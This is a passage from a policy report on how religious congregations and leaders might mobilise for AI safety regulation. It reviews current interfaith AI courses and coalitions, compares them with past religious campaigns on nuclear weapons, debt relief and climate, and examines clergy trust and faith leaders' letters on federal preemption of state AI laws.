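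AI safety has few bridging ties to religion. Most people in the field are secular, so few have a friend at church who could invite them to speak. Some religious groups also have few ties to one another. In Putnam's surveys, Americans viewed Muslims, Mormons and Buddhists more sceptically than other religious groups, which Putnam explained by saying that most Americans didn't know any (Elmhurst University, *Devout, Diverse and Tolerant*). People who got to know someone of another faith became more tolerant of other religions generally. That is encouraging for interfaith work on AI, but a coalition may have to spend its first months introducing its members to one another.

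A few organisations already provide such ties. AI and Faith has 200 experts in 19 countries, according to IslamiCity, a Muslim organisation that works with it. Chow reports that the Faith Family Technology network brings religious leaders together with technologists and policy writers every week. Both mostly connect leaders and specialists, who then have to reach ordinary congregants.

### Religious Voices and Responsible AI

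The most developed attempt to reach congregations is Religious Voices and Responsible AI, which AI and Faith runs with the Institute for Security and Technology on a grant from the Future of Life Institute. It has produced two free courses, one for evangelical Christians and one for Muslims. Each has five units and a guide for group leaders. The Christian course also has videos, and the Muslim one has slides.

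The units combine the basics of AI with theology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026), in which the partners named their advisers, says the materials will cover knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of rapidly advancing technologies. It also mentions control and alignment, so this is one of the few congregational projects that plainly include AI safety in the strict sense.

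The Institute for Security and Technology recommends four steps: gather a group, study the units, decide how to apply them, and then join discussions at home, in the local community and on public policy. Members decide in the fifth unit, and the organisers expect people in the same group to choose differently. The course takes a Christian group five to ten hours and a Muslim group seven and a half to ten. This is a serious commitment, about as much time as an average evangelical in Campbell's data gave to church work in two to four weeks.

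The project tested the courses with eight local partners. The seven it names are Gateway City Church in San Jose; Lake Avenue Church, Reflection Church and Uncommon Voices Collective in Pasadena; the IMAN Center in Kirkland, Washington; Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland; and Zaytuna College in Berkeley. These are probably easier places than most, because they are in or near technology hubs and Jawad Khaki of the IMAN Center sits on the project's steering committee. A rural church with no engineers and no link to the project would be a harder test.

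The output is two finished courses and a set of pilots. The organisers used feedback from the pilots to decide how long each unit should take, but they have not published how many people took part, finished, or contacted an official afterwards. The work is also recent, as the pilots had not yet begun in late June 2026, according to *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026), and the courses came out in November.

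At the launch in 2025, the partners also planned a "civic engagement hub" that would list public consultations and other ways to take part. The hub could matter more than any of the units, since people who are concerned after finishing a course need a way to act on that concern. In November 2026 the project's website had no separate section for the hub, though its additional resources may include some of these opportunities.

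Vish and Khan, who work on the project, like the idea of "digital sobriety" in the pope's encyclical because both Christians and Muslims recognise it. But they note that it treats AI use as a personal choice, when much of the problem needs national and global policy. A group could finish the course, agree to spend less time with chatbots and think it had done enough.

### Faith Leaders for Secure AI

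The Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, instead recruits leaders first. Pastors, theologians and whole denominations can join its coalition or use its materials without joining. These include an eight-week small-group study called "Creatures at the Threshold", about discipleship, worship and obedience in the age of AI, and a handbook with sermon ideas, model policy guidance and a benediction. The coalition scheduled its first open call, an hour on Zoom, for 23 June 2026.

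In a draft web page, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, The Alliance for Secure AI reassures busy pastors that they don't need to understand the technology, that the coalition is "not another program for your church to run", and that joining commits them to nothing beyond what they choose. Members can stay private and just read a monthly digest.

Low demands should attract more names, but the research on strict churches suggests that those churches get committed members partly because they demand a lot of them. A coalition that anyone can join without obligations will include many people who agree with it but will never do anything, so even a long list of signatories would be little guide to how many would turn up. The page doesn't give the number of members, groups that have used the study, or people who acted afterwards.

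In November 2025 Michael Grayston, a pastor and founding voice of the coalition, led a discussion of AI risks at LifeFamily Austin, a church in Texas. According to Chow, the discussion touched on teenagers' growing use of AI companions, and Grayston spoke the next day about a fear that they will become more and more isolated. A congregation has clear reasons to care about this, but nobody seems to have followed up with members to find out whether it leads them to worry about uncontrollable AI.

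### Nigeria, Black churches and Latter-day Saints

The meeting in Abuja on 19–21 November 2024 is the clearest example of bridging. The Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body, agreed that religious leaders should take the lead in setting the country's direction on AI, including through education and governance. The Future of Life Institute, which co-organised the meeting, says two national newspapers, the Nigerian Tribune and Vanguard, covered the joint communiqué.

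Nearly all Nigerians are Christian or Muslim, so these two bodies could in principle reach an enormous number of people. Any agreement between Christian and Muslim leaders also has some value in a country where their communities have often been in violent conflict. But the institute reports no sermons, local meetings or policy changes that followed the communiqué and the newspaper coverage.

Later African meetings have also mostly involved leaders. In October 2026, Christian, Muslim and interfaith leaders met technology experts and policymakers in Nairobi. They discussed young people's well-being, radicalisation and how AI systems represent African languages and values, according to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable*. These are reasonable priorities, but they are not closely related to loss of control over AI.

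Black churches in the United States have perhaps the strongest record of organising worshippers for political action, since much of the civil rights movement organised through them. Some of their leaders worry more that AI will leave people out than that it is being developed too fast. Lacey (2026), in *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, calls on Black faith leaders to help develop AI so that it doesn't leave underserved communities behind. A campaign to slow AI down would have to explain why a slowdown wouldn't leave those communities further behind. There is no count yet of churches that have responded to Lacey's call.

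Latter-day Saints are a good example of a strict church with great capacity to mobilise. In 2008 their leaders asked members in California to give time and money to a ballot measure against same-sex marriage, and thousands did. Nothing comparable has happened on AI. Elder Gong, a member of the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of the church's highest governing bodies, spoke at the Salt Lake City meeting in November 2025. His speech gives the subject some standing, but it is much weaker than a request to every congregation.

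Some of the effort has gone into research instead. Brigham Young University, which the church owns, joined Notre Dame, Baylor and Yeshiva universities to test how AI models handle religion, and they found significant biases and gaps (Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026)). Companies could use the results to make chatbots describe religions more fairly, but this would not help make a powerful system controllable.

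### What limits recruitment

Fewer people attend congregations than used to. In *Bowling Alone*, Putnam estimated that involvement in religious activities had fallen by 25 to 50 percent since the 1950s and 1960s. According to Christianity Today's *Church as Civics 101*, the sociologist Nancy Ammerman replied that Putnam underestimated the civic vitality of America's 300,000 congregations. Both could be right, since a smaller congregation can still be active. Verba and colleagues found that free time depends on whether people have jobs, working spouses and young children, so an ageing congregation with many retired members may have more hours for volunteering than a younger one.

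Technical knowledge is harder to find in congregations. The Alliance is right that a pastor can say what a human being is worth without knowing how a language model works. But a legislator may ask whether a bill would cover open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), and an appeal to human dignity would not be much of an answer. Congregations near technology companies could ask engineers among their members for help, but some of those engineers will work for those companies, which could lead to disputes within the congregation.

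AI also has to compete with a congregation's other concerns for volunteers' time. Writing just after the 1996 election, Verba and colleagues thought that American religious politics centred on social issues, abortion above all. Members also give time to poverty, immigration and building repairs. Advocates can reply that AI affects many of these causes, but pastors hear the same argument from other campaigns.

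The most serious difficulty for AI safety seems to be that many religious leaders mainly want to use AI well. ChurchNext (2026) offers churches a four-session course on understanding and using it. In *Imam 2.0*, the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America trains imams to use it for translation, newsletters and promoting mosque events. McGrath's *AI Ethical Framework* (2025) describes evangelical responses ranging from outright resistance to enthusiastic adoption, with some people calling AI a tool of the enemy and others a gift of providence. DeLashmutt's *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (2026) accepts that North Atlantic fears about AI are justified but argues that resistance can be a luxury for institutions with fewer inherited resources.

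People can use AI and still want limits on it, just as drivers can support speed limits. But a pastor who has just learned to save four hours a week with a chatbot may not be receptive to the claim that its makers are reckless. Courses on using AI could also help, because they already bring together the people organisers want to reach and could add a session on the most advanced systems at little cost.

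### From members reached to letters written

Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) reports that participants in an October 2025 summit in Rome said the world's 6 billion people of faith needed to mobilise now to influence AI labs. A rough calculation shows how quickly a large potential audience shrinks to the people who act. Suppose an organisation offers a five-unit course to 1,000 American congregations and hopes that people who finish it will write to a legislator. The numbers in the middle column below are assumptions chosen to be plausible, and none comes from the projects above.

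| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation contacts congregations | 1,000, with 150 adults each | 150,000 members |
| Leaders agree to hold the course | 5% | 50 congregations with 7,500 members |
| Members join the group | 10% | 750 people |
| They finish it | 60% | 450 people |
| Somebody personally asks them to write | 50% | 225 people |
| They write | 40% | 90 letters |

Ninety letters from 150,000 members is six for every 10,000. Spread across the 435 House districts, the letters would average about one for every five representatives, too few for anyone to notice. They could matter if they all went to the members of one state committee before a close vote.

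The steps multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. The personal request is probably the easiest to improve. If somebody asked everyone who finished, the total would rise to 180 letters without reaching any new congregations. Persuading 20% of leaders instead of 5% would alone raise it to 360, and doing both would give 720. Getting more leaders to agree will probably require the links between congregations described earlier, because a pastor will trust a colleague who has run the course more than an email from Washington.

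Instead of running the course, a pastor could announce a letter-writing campaign after the service. If the same 50 congregations did this and 1% of their 7,500 members responded (also an assumption), they would produce 75 letters for a few minutes' work. The 450 people who finished the course would have spent at least 2,250 hours on it, or 25 hours for each of the 90 letters. The course is hard to justify on letters alone. The case for it depends on the few people who go on to testify, answer a legislator's questions or organise the next group, and the calculation does not count those contributions.

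Real figures would be easy to collect, and the pilot congregations would be a good place to start. Each group's leader could record how many people started and finished, then ask them three months later whether they had contacted anyone.

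## What earlier religious campaigns achieved on nuclear weapons, debt and climate

Nobody has published such figures for AI, so the best evidence of what a religious campaign can achieve comes from older causes. Since the 1980s, churches have taken sides on nuclear weapons, the debts of poor countries and climate change, which are also large, technical problems. The debt campaign won money from a reluctant US Congress. The US Catholic bishops seem to have shifted Catholic opinion on arms spending, but only briefly. An evangelical campaign on climate change collapsed, and Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment had at most a small effect on American opinion.

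### The Catholic bishops and the arms race

In May 1983 the U.S. Catholic bishops issued *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter (formal teaching from bishops to their people). They accepted, under strict conditions, that a country could keep nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but they condemned attacks on civilians and called for an end to the arms race. This was close to the position of the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people had already marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in the same week that the bishops approved their letter. Because the bishops joined the movement near its height, their influence is hard to separate from everyone else's.

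The General Social Survey asked a new national sample in most years whether the country spent too much on "the military, armaments and defense". Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, compared the 1983 and 1984 surveys and found a 20% increase in opposition to arms spending among Catholics.

*Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (Wald, 1992) found weaknesses in the data behind this result. The question was about military spending in general, while the bishops had written mainly about nuclear weapons. The survey's organisers also tested three wordings in 1984, and Greeley used only the one-third of respondents who heard the old wording. The survey reached about 1,500 people that year, so if a quarter were Catholic, the 1984 figure came from only about 120 Catholics, with a margin of error of around nine points. Wald added the people who heard a second wording, because their answers followed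 the same pattern, and still found a sharp shift. Kenski and Lockwood found a difference between Catholics and Protestants only on the old wording and suspected that there was no real difference.

Wald concluded that the letter provoked a short-lived reaction against military spending. The reaction was strongest among Catholics with close ties to the church, as one would expect if the letter caused it, and Catholic opinion on other spending stayed about the same. By 1985, however, Catholics were only 5% more likely than Protestants to tell Gallup that the country spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter. None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they cannot show that any particular Catholic changed their mind after hearing from the bishops.

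Most Catholics probably never heard of the bishops' letter on nuclear weapons. Four years after its release, fewer than a third volunteered that they knew of it. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In a 1989 survey that Wald cites, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70% had received political guidance from clergy on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. The bishops' national office distributed information but gave parishes no programme for discussing the letter. Before the letter's release, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann told Time, for *Bishops and the Bomb*, that it would have little long-term effect if it ended up "in a file cabinet some place".

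*Bishops and Scholars*, a review of the debate over the bishops' letter, found that the letter had also persuaded few of the specialists who wrote about the ethics of deterrence.

### Jubilee 2000 and the price of debt relief

Jubilee 2000 asked rich countries to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest ones by the end of 2000. Its name comes from the Book of Leviticus, in which God tells the Israelites to free slaves and forgive debts every fifty years. Martin Dent, who taught at Keele University in England, had the idea in the early 1990s, and the campaign formally began in 1996. About 50,000 supporters formed a human chain around a summit of rich countries in Birmingham in 1998. Organisers said the petition gathered about 24 million signatures.

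At their 1999 summit in Cologne, rich countries promised about $27 billion in new debt relief. Congress still had to fund the American share, and Republicans who had pledged to cut foreign aid controlled both houses. In October 2000, Congress approved $435 million. The aid group Bread for the World gave much of the credit to churches, according to Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000* (2000), though the group was part of the campaign.

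The political scientist Joshua Busby offers a more careful explanation in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007). He argues that a moral campaign is most likely to succeed when its demand costs little and fits values that a country already holds. If the cost is high, success depends on whether the "gatekeepers", the few people with the power to block a policy, think those values are worth the cost. Debt relief would cost the United States only about $3.7 billion in all, because officials had already written down the loans. The Catholic magazine Commonweal also pointed out at the time that poor countries could never have repaid much of the debt.

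The United States has more gatekeepers than most countries. Busby interviewed officials, congressional staff and campaigners to find out what had influenced seven of these gatekeepers.

| Gatekeeper | Position in 2000 | What moved them, in Busby's account |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Summers | Treasury secretary | The debts were bad loans that nobody would repay |
| John Kasich | Chair, House Budget Committee | Relief would free money for schools and health care |
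| Jim Leach | Chair, House Banking Committee | Mostly the financial case |
| Spencer Bachus | Chair, House Banking subcommittee | Christian faith |
| Jesse Helms | Chair, Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Christian faith, after approaches from religious conservatives and the singer Bono |
| Sonny Callahan | Chair, House Appropriations subcommittee | Complaints from churches, and too few votes to stop the money |
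| Phil Gramm | Chair, Senate Banking Committee | Political pressure, including an appeal by the broadcaster Pat Robertson to viewers in Texas |

Religious conviction won over two of the seven, and pressure from religious people helped stop two more from blocking the money. The other three accepted an economic argument. Religious support may still have been decisive, because the votes were close. In July 2000 the House voted 216 to 211 for an amendment that added $155 million. The 26 Republicans who voted for it included several religious conservatives, and it would have failed if three supporters had switched sides.

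The campaign managed this without a mass movement in the United States. Its national rally in April 2000 drew 6,000 people, and Summers later said that refusing "wouldn't have been a political disaster". Members of Congress received a small but significant number of letters and visits in their districts. Bono realised there was no time to build a larger base and went straight to the gatekeepers. A former aide to Helms thought the senator's support could sway up to 25 of the Senate's most conservative members, because they did not expect Helms to be soft on foreign aid.

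Busby's evidence has limits. Much of it is what participants remembered several years later, and Busby accepts that the story of Helms weeping may be apocryphal. The wider theory rests on seven countries, which Busby sorts by their share of the debt and by how many people call themselves religious. The cutoff for a country whose values suited the campaign is 50% religious, and France (49.97%) falls just below it while Britain (51.5%) falls just above. Japan also agreed to full cancellation, although the religious appeal meant little there. Campaigners and other governments persuaded it by presenting debt relief as a test of its international standing.

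By March 2007, 22 countries had qualified for more than $24.5 billion in debt reduction. The World Bank estimated that debt payments in the countries covered by the scheme fell from 23.5% of government revenue in 1998–1999 to 11.7% in 2005. Busby calls this a political success but leaves open whether it reduced poverty.

### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

On 8 February 2006, 86 American evangelical leaders called for a federal law to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. They included the megachurch pastors Rick Warren, who was also a best-selling author, and Leith Anderson. Their campaign, the Evangelical Climate Initiative, advertised in newspapers and on television and radio. Its organisers hoped that evangelicals could win enough Republican support to pass a climate law.

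Secular foundations paid for much of the initiative. The Hewlett Foundation designated a $475,000 grant for it, and the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund also contributed, according to Baptist Press, the Southern Baptist news service. Hewlett also funded Planned Parenthood, so anti-abortion groups attacked the initiative for taking Hewlett's money, and one of them, Operation Rescue, told it to return the grant. Jim Jewell, a spokesman for the initiative, replied that the grant showed only "some agreement that global warming is going to hurt people", and that the signatories had played no part in the decision to accept it. This was a reasonable defence, but having to make it meant that the campaign spent its first weeks talking about abortion.

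The more damaging opposition came from other evangelical leaders. *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles, 2015) traces it to a network started by Calvin Beisner, a free-market theologian, with help from a conservative policy group. In January 2006, before the launch, the network urged the National Association of Evangelicals to take no position on global warming. Richard Cizik, the association's chief lobbyist and the best-known evangelical supporter of climate action, then withdrew his name from the statement. James Dobson, whose radio programme reached millions of evangelicals, attacked Cizik on air, and in 2007 Dobson and others urged the association to push him out. Cizik resigned in December 2008 after expressing openness to same-sex civil unions.

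The House passed a climate bill in June 2009 with eight Republican votes, nearly all from the party's left wing. The bill died in the Senate a year later. Pat Robertson, who had helped the debt campaign and appeared in an advertisement for climate action in 2008, was denying climate change by 2012. Pew found a 12 percent drop between 2006 and 2008 in evangelicals who saw solid evidence of warming, according to Christianity Today's *What about green evangelicals?* (2008). The drop shows that the initiative had failed to win them over, but it doesn't prove that the counter-campaign changed their minds, since other Republicans were also becoming more sceptical.

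Bean and Teles attribute the collapse to the initiative's lack of "mobilized power", a base of supporters who wanted a law badly enough to fight other evangelicals for it. The initiative did have "convening power", the ability to bring leaders together and get their signatures. But none of the megachurch pastors who had signed criticised Dobson publicly for the attacks on Cizik. One signatory, the magazine editor Andy Crouch, described himself as "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures".

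Some pastors did try to involve their members. Joel Hunter, who led a large church in Florida, distributed 20,000 pamphlets on environmental care to other pastors, according to The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Evangelical-Environmental Alliance?*. Yet the assistant pastor who ran his church's environmental work avoided discussing climate change for fear of putting members off. Peter Illyn, an evangelical environmentalist, said that opponents didn't need to win the argument: "They just have to create a debate". A busy pastor who saw experts disagreeing would pick a safer cause, such as digging a well in Africa.

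The initiative's organisers had wanted to build local support first. Jim Ball, who led the group behind it, estimated that connecting ordinary evangelicals to a policy fight would take three to five years, but found that most foundations would pay only for campaigns on particular bills. A 1996 campaign had encouraged this approach. A tiny group of evangelicals won wide publicity for defending the Endangered Species Act, and environmental funders concluded that a few religious spokespeople could make a real difference. That fight had provoked much less opposition, and it is unclear whether the group changed any votes even then.

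Slow local work did have some results. In Georgia, an interfaith group helped Southern Baptist churches cut their energy bills and taught members to do the same at home. Lay leaders from five of the churches later phoned their electricity cooperative to oppose three new coal plants, and two of the plants were never built. Bean and Teles give the calls part of the credit.

The distinction between the two kinds of power is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that a stronger base would have saved the climate bill. Republican leaders had decided to oppose almost everything President Obama proposed, and the bill threatened the coal and oil industries. Barrett Duke, policy director of the Southern Baptist commission that later wrote the 2019 statement on AI, had been open to persuasion in the early 2000s, but he told Bean and Teles that the larger obstacle was the proposed remedy, "a complete restructuring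 of the economy". Hewlett, which helped fund the initiative, also funded the project for which Bean and Teles wrote their study, although the study criticizes the foundations.

### *Laudato si'* and the "Francis effect"

Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment, on 18 June 2015. It called climate change a moral problem and endorsed the scientific consensus on its causes. Researchers knew it was coming, so they could interview people beforehand, which Greeley and Wald had been unable to do.

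A team from Yale and George Mason universities interviewed the same 905 people, 222 of them Catholic, in the spring and again in October. Commonweal reports that the share of Catholics who were certain global warming was happening rose by 13 points, to 44%. Among all Americans it rose by six points, which implies a rise of roughly four among non-Catholics. The researchers called this "the Francis effect". About 35% of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views, most of them only "a little". Only 18% of Catholics had heard the pope's views discussed in church, while 56% had come across them in the media, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015).

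The share of Catholics who thought that humans cause global warming, one of the encyclical's main points, did not rise. The share who called it a major moral issue rose from 18% to 23%, which could be chance in a group of 222. Francis had also visited the United States in September, so the October answers reflect the visit and the news coverage as well as the encyclical. People's own accounts of what influenced them are also a poor guide. In a separate survey of 1,330 adults that autumn, only 20% of Catholics and 5% of others said that the pope had influenced them, according to Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2015). The first survey may have produced a higher figure because it let people choose "a little".

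*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) reached a less hopeful conclusion. The study used telephone interviews with 2,755 people, half in the week before the encyclical and half in the two weeks after, and compared those who had heard of it with those who hadn't. On average the two groups were equally concerned about climate change. But liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics followed the same pattern as everyone else. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also rated the pope as less credible on climate change than those who didn't.

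These differences were small. On a standardised scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the extra polarisation among people who knew of the encyclical was about 0.11, compared with 0.32 for political leaning. The encyclical may not have caused the extra polarisation, because people with strong views may follow the news more closely and so be more likely to hear about an encyclical. Li and colleagues checked this by interviewing 602 people twice. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between interviews did not become significantly more polarised on climate change, though the team could easily have missed a small effect in a group of that size. Conservatives again seemed to lower their opinion of the pope's credibility, which makes the loss of credibility the firmer of the two findings.

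Both teams could be right, because average concern could rise a little while the gap between left and right widens. Li and colleagues also finished their interviews before the papal visit. Landrum (2022) reviewed this research and found strong evidence that liberals and conservatives responded differently, and weaker evidence of small, possibly temporary overall gains.

Regular churchgoers may have responded more than other Catholics. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used a panel from March and October 2015, apparently the Yale and George Mason one. Catholics who attended church every week moved further towards supporting climate action than other people did. Support also tended to rise among people who became more certain that warming was real and, to a lesser extent, among those who came to see it as a religious issue. This is a correlation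 in what must be a small group, and two of the supporting results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. It still gives campaigners a reason to question the assumption that clergy should leave the facts to scientists.

Churchgoers could respond to the encyclical only if someone told them about it, and most American bishops rarely did so in print. Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke (2021) examined more than 12,000 columns that bishops in 171 of the 178 US Catholic dioceses published between June 2014 and June 2019, according to Newswise's *U.S. Bishops Silent on Moral Issue of Climate Change, New Study Finds*. Only 93 mentioned climate change. Of these, 56 described it as real, according to Inside Climate News' *Catholic Bishops in the US Largely Ignore the Pope's Concern*. Nine named a particular policy, according to Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke's *Study* in Religion News Service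 (2021).

They suspect that the bishops' conservative politics explains the silence, but acknowledge that their data can't prove it. Bishops also communicate outside their columns. The bishops' conference reports that US bishops made more than 110 statements on the encyclical, that there were also discussion guides and help with homilies, and that it made the environment a priority for 2017–2020 (USCCB 2025). The bishops therefore did more than their columns suggest, but a parishioner who read only the diocesan newspaper would have seen little of it.

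### What the debt campaign had that the others lacked

Four conditions separate the debt campaign from the rest.

| Condition | *The Challenge of Peace* | Jubilee 2000 | Evangelical Climate Initiative | *Laudato si'* in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific demand | Partly: a halt to the arms race, within a long moral argument | Yes: cancel unpayable debts by the end of 2000 | Partly: a federal law to cut emissions | No: broad changes in economies and ways of life |
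| Low cost to the decision-maker | No | Yes | No | No |
| Allies on both political sides | Some | Yes | A few, most of whom left | Few |
| Leaders who repeat the message locally | Few | Enough to reach key members of Congress | Few | Few |

Four cases can't show which condition matters most, because the campaigns that did badly lacked several at once. Cost is the most likely candidate. Busby thinks climate campaigners had a harder task than debt campaigners mainly because they asked for much larger changes. Countries do sometimes accept high costs, and Busby cites Britain's campaign against the slave trade as an example. The conditions also affect one another. A demand that costs little to meet attracts allies from both sides, and pastors find it easier to repeat a message that doesn't divide their members.

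### How far AI resembles each case

Religious groups have made several different demands about AI, and each would cost a different amount to meet, so "AI" is too broad to compare with any of these campaigns.

Opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws most closely resembles the campaign for debt relief. The demand is specific, a vote in Congress sets the deadline, and rejecting preemption requires no public spending. Conservatives can support it to protect children or states' rights, and progressives can support it to restrain large companies. The main difference is that no industry stood to lose much from debt relief, whereas AI companies have good reason to want a single federal rule.

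A ban on superintelligence looks more like the nuclear freeze. Both ask rivals to stop together and depend on each side being able to check that the other has stopped. The freeze movement had the advantages that everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do and inspectors could count missiles. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, and governments would have to agree on a definition before they could ban one. In cost, a ban is closer to climate policy, since it would take away the product that some of the world's richest companies are trying to build.

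Climate change offers the clearest warning about opponents. Beisner's network only had to persuade pastors that climate scientists disagreed, even though most of them agreed. AI researchers do disagree about how likely loss of control is, so opponents of a ban would have an easier job. Religious leaders may therefore need to explain why many researchers take the risk seriously, as well as what human dignity requires. If Schonfeld and Winter-Levy are right, explaining the risk could do more to build support for a law than appealing to dignity.

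Americans are not yet as firmly divided by party over AI as they were over climate change in 2015, and some evangelical leaders who support President Trump have already criticised the administration's approach to AI. A conservative Catholic who hears Pope Leo's warnings about AI therefore has less reason to choose between the pope and a party. This could change quickly. In 2006 environmentalists thought climate change could be a bipartisan issue, but by 2010 few Republicans in Congress would support a climate bill.

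AI safety funders can also learn from the case of the Endangered Species Act. The fight over preemption does not show that the same religious leaders' signatures could win a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would provoke far stronger opposition and the groups would need members willing to argue with their own political allies. The Future of Life Institute favours religious grants that produce results within a year, whereas Ball thought the local work alone would take three to five years. At that pace, congregations that began in 2026 would not be ready for a hard fight until some time between 2029 and 2031, which is too late if superintelligence arrives before then.

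## Religious leaders as advocates before lawmakers and the public

Religious leaders can approach lawmakers without waiting years for their congregations to organise. Since June 2025, American clergy and heads of religious organisations have written to Congress about state AI laws and autonomous weapons, and some have called for limits on superintelligence. They twice opposed federal preemption of these laws, and Congress dropped it both times. Many other people also opposed it, which weakens the evidence that religious leaders influenced the outcome.

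### How religious leaders lend legitimacy

Suppose an AI safety group asks a Republican senator to vote against preemption. The senator may never have heard of the group, may suspect that it leans left, and may wonder who funds it. If the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, an umbrella body for evangelical denominations, makes the same request, the senator knows the messenger and may trust them. Many voters in the senator's state, and perhaps the senator, share the messenger's faith, so an argument about the image of God needs little explanation. The association also doesn't sell AI, so nobody will suspect it of trying to hold back a rival.

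An appeal from religious leaders can work without changing a senator's mind. A senator who already dislikes a bill but fears party leaders can cite a letter from pastors, which is easier to defend to constituents than a forecast by computer scientists.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit focused on AI safety, brought together some of the religious opposition to preemption and believes this opposition helped. Chris MacKenzie, its vice president of communications, told Chow that some members of Congress, "especially on the right, are really guided by their faith", and that faith leaders have a real impact on them. His organisation works with Congress and is well placed to judge, but it also has an interest in making its allies sound influential. The claim fits Busby's finding that faith won over some of the gatekeepers on debt relief.

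Religious leaders can lose the appearance of independence if an AI safety group helps them organise a letter, as they can if they accept grants from the Future of Life Institute. They would be in a stronger position if they had written the letter and raised the issue themselves.

### How much Americans trust clergy

Americans trust clergy less than this account assumes. In a December 2025 poll on the honesty and ethics of 21 occupations, clergy's rating fell to a record low, according to Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*. Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026) reports that only 27% of adults rated them high or very high, while 48% rated them average and 18% low or very low. Before 1999, clergy and pharmacists usually topped the list. Confidence in organised religion has also fallen, from 36% in 2025 to 33% in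 2026, according to figures quoted in Sharper Iron's *Americans’ Confidence in the Church Falls Back Near Record-Low* (2026).

Clergy only need to be trusted more than the people they are arguing with. Gallup found that more Americans rate clergy's ethics as high than as low, and that the opposite is true of business executives. Only 7% gave members of Congress a high rating. Republicans and people who lean Republican were 15 points more likely than Democrats to rate clergy highly, which supports MacKenzie's view that faith leaders matter most on the right. The survey asked about clergy in general, and churchgoers may well think better of their own pastor.

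Religious leaders who advocate for AI policies also risk being seen as too political. More than half of Americans say religion plays a positive role in society, but most want houses of worship to stay out of day-to-day politics (Pew Research Center, 2026). A pastor who calls autonomous weapons immoral will probably not draw this objection, but one who tells members which version of a preemption clause to support might.

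### What believers think about AI

Pollsters have asked believers more about AI in church than about AI catastrophes. In September 2025, Lifeway Research (2026), which studies Protestant churches, surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. Of these, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the others, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. The gap is too large to be chance. But people can worry about AI-written sermons without having considered whether humans could lose control of AI.

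Pastors' concerns are also mostly practical. Christianity Daily reports that 84% worry about inaccurate content, 81% about checking sources and 76% about bias. Fewer (55%) raised the theological point that God has always communicated through human beings.

An older poll, taken soon after ChatGPT's release, measured views on risk more directly. It found that 32% of evangelicals strongly agreed that AI can be dangerous for society, compared with 24% of other Christians, according to Business Insider. In the same poll, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI posed risks to civilisation. AI has changed so much since then that these numbers are a poor guide to current opinion, and they leave out Muslims, Jews, Hindus and other non-Christians.

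Surveys of the whole public allow a rough inference about believers. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a poll in which 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. About 28% of American adults have no religious affiliation. If the same is true of voters, then at least about two-thirds of religiously affiliated voters called regulation urgent, even if every unaffiliated voter did. On the most advanced systems, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation, and that most did not support building human-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits, which may have influenced its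 choice of questions.

Religious leaders who ask for AI regulation therefore probably hold views close to those of their members. They don't need to persuade many people that AI needs rules, but they could persuade members and lawmakers to treat those rules as a priority.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators then revised the moratorium so that states would have to stop regulating AI to get federal broadband money.

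Religious groups responded in June. Chow reports that a group of influential Catholic bishops sent Congress a letter with AI policy recommendations. The bishops set out general principles, while evangelical and interfaith leaders attacked the moratorium itself.

The Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers on 23 June. Fourteen people and one organisation signed the letter, including Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals; Gabriel and Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition; the imam Abdullah Antepli of Duke University; and the two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government.

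They argued mainly that the people closest to a community often know best what it needs, and that states have long tested policies that the country later adopted. They said a moratorium would exclude local lawmakers and "communities of faith and conscience" from decisions about AI in schools, courts, hospitals and homes, and leave those decisions mostly to large technology companies. They called the broadband condition "coercion". They also supported a strong federal framework, as long as it strengthened the states' role and didn't replace it.

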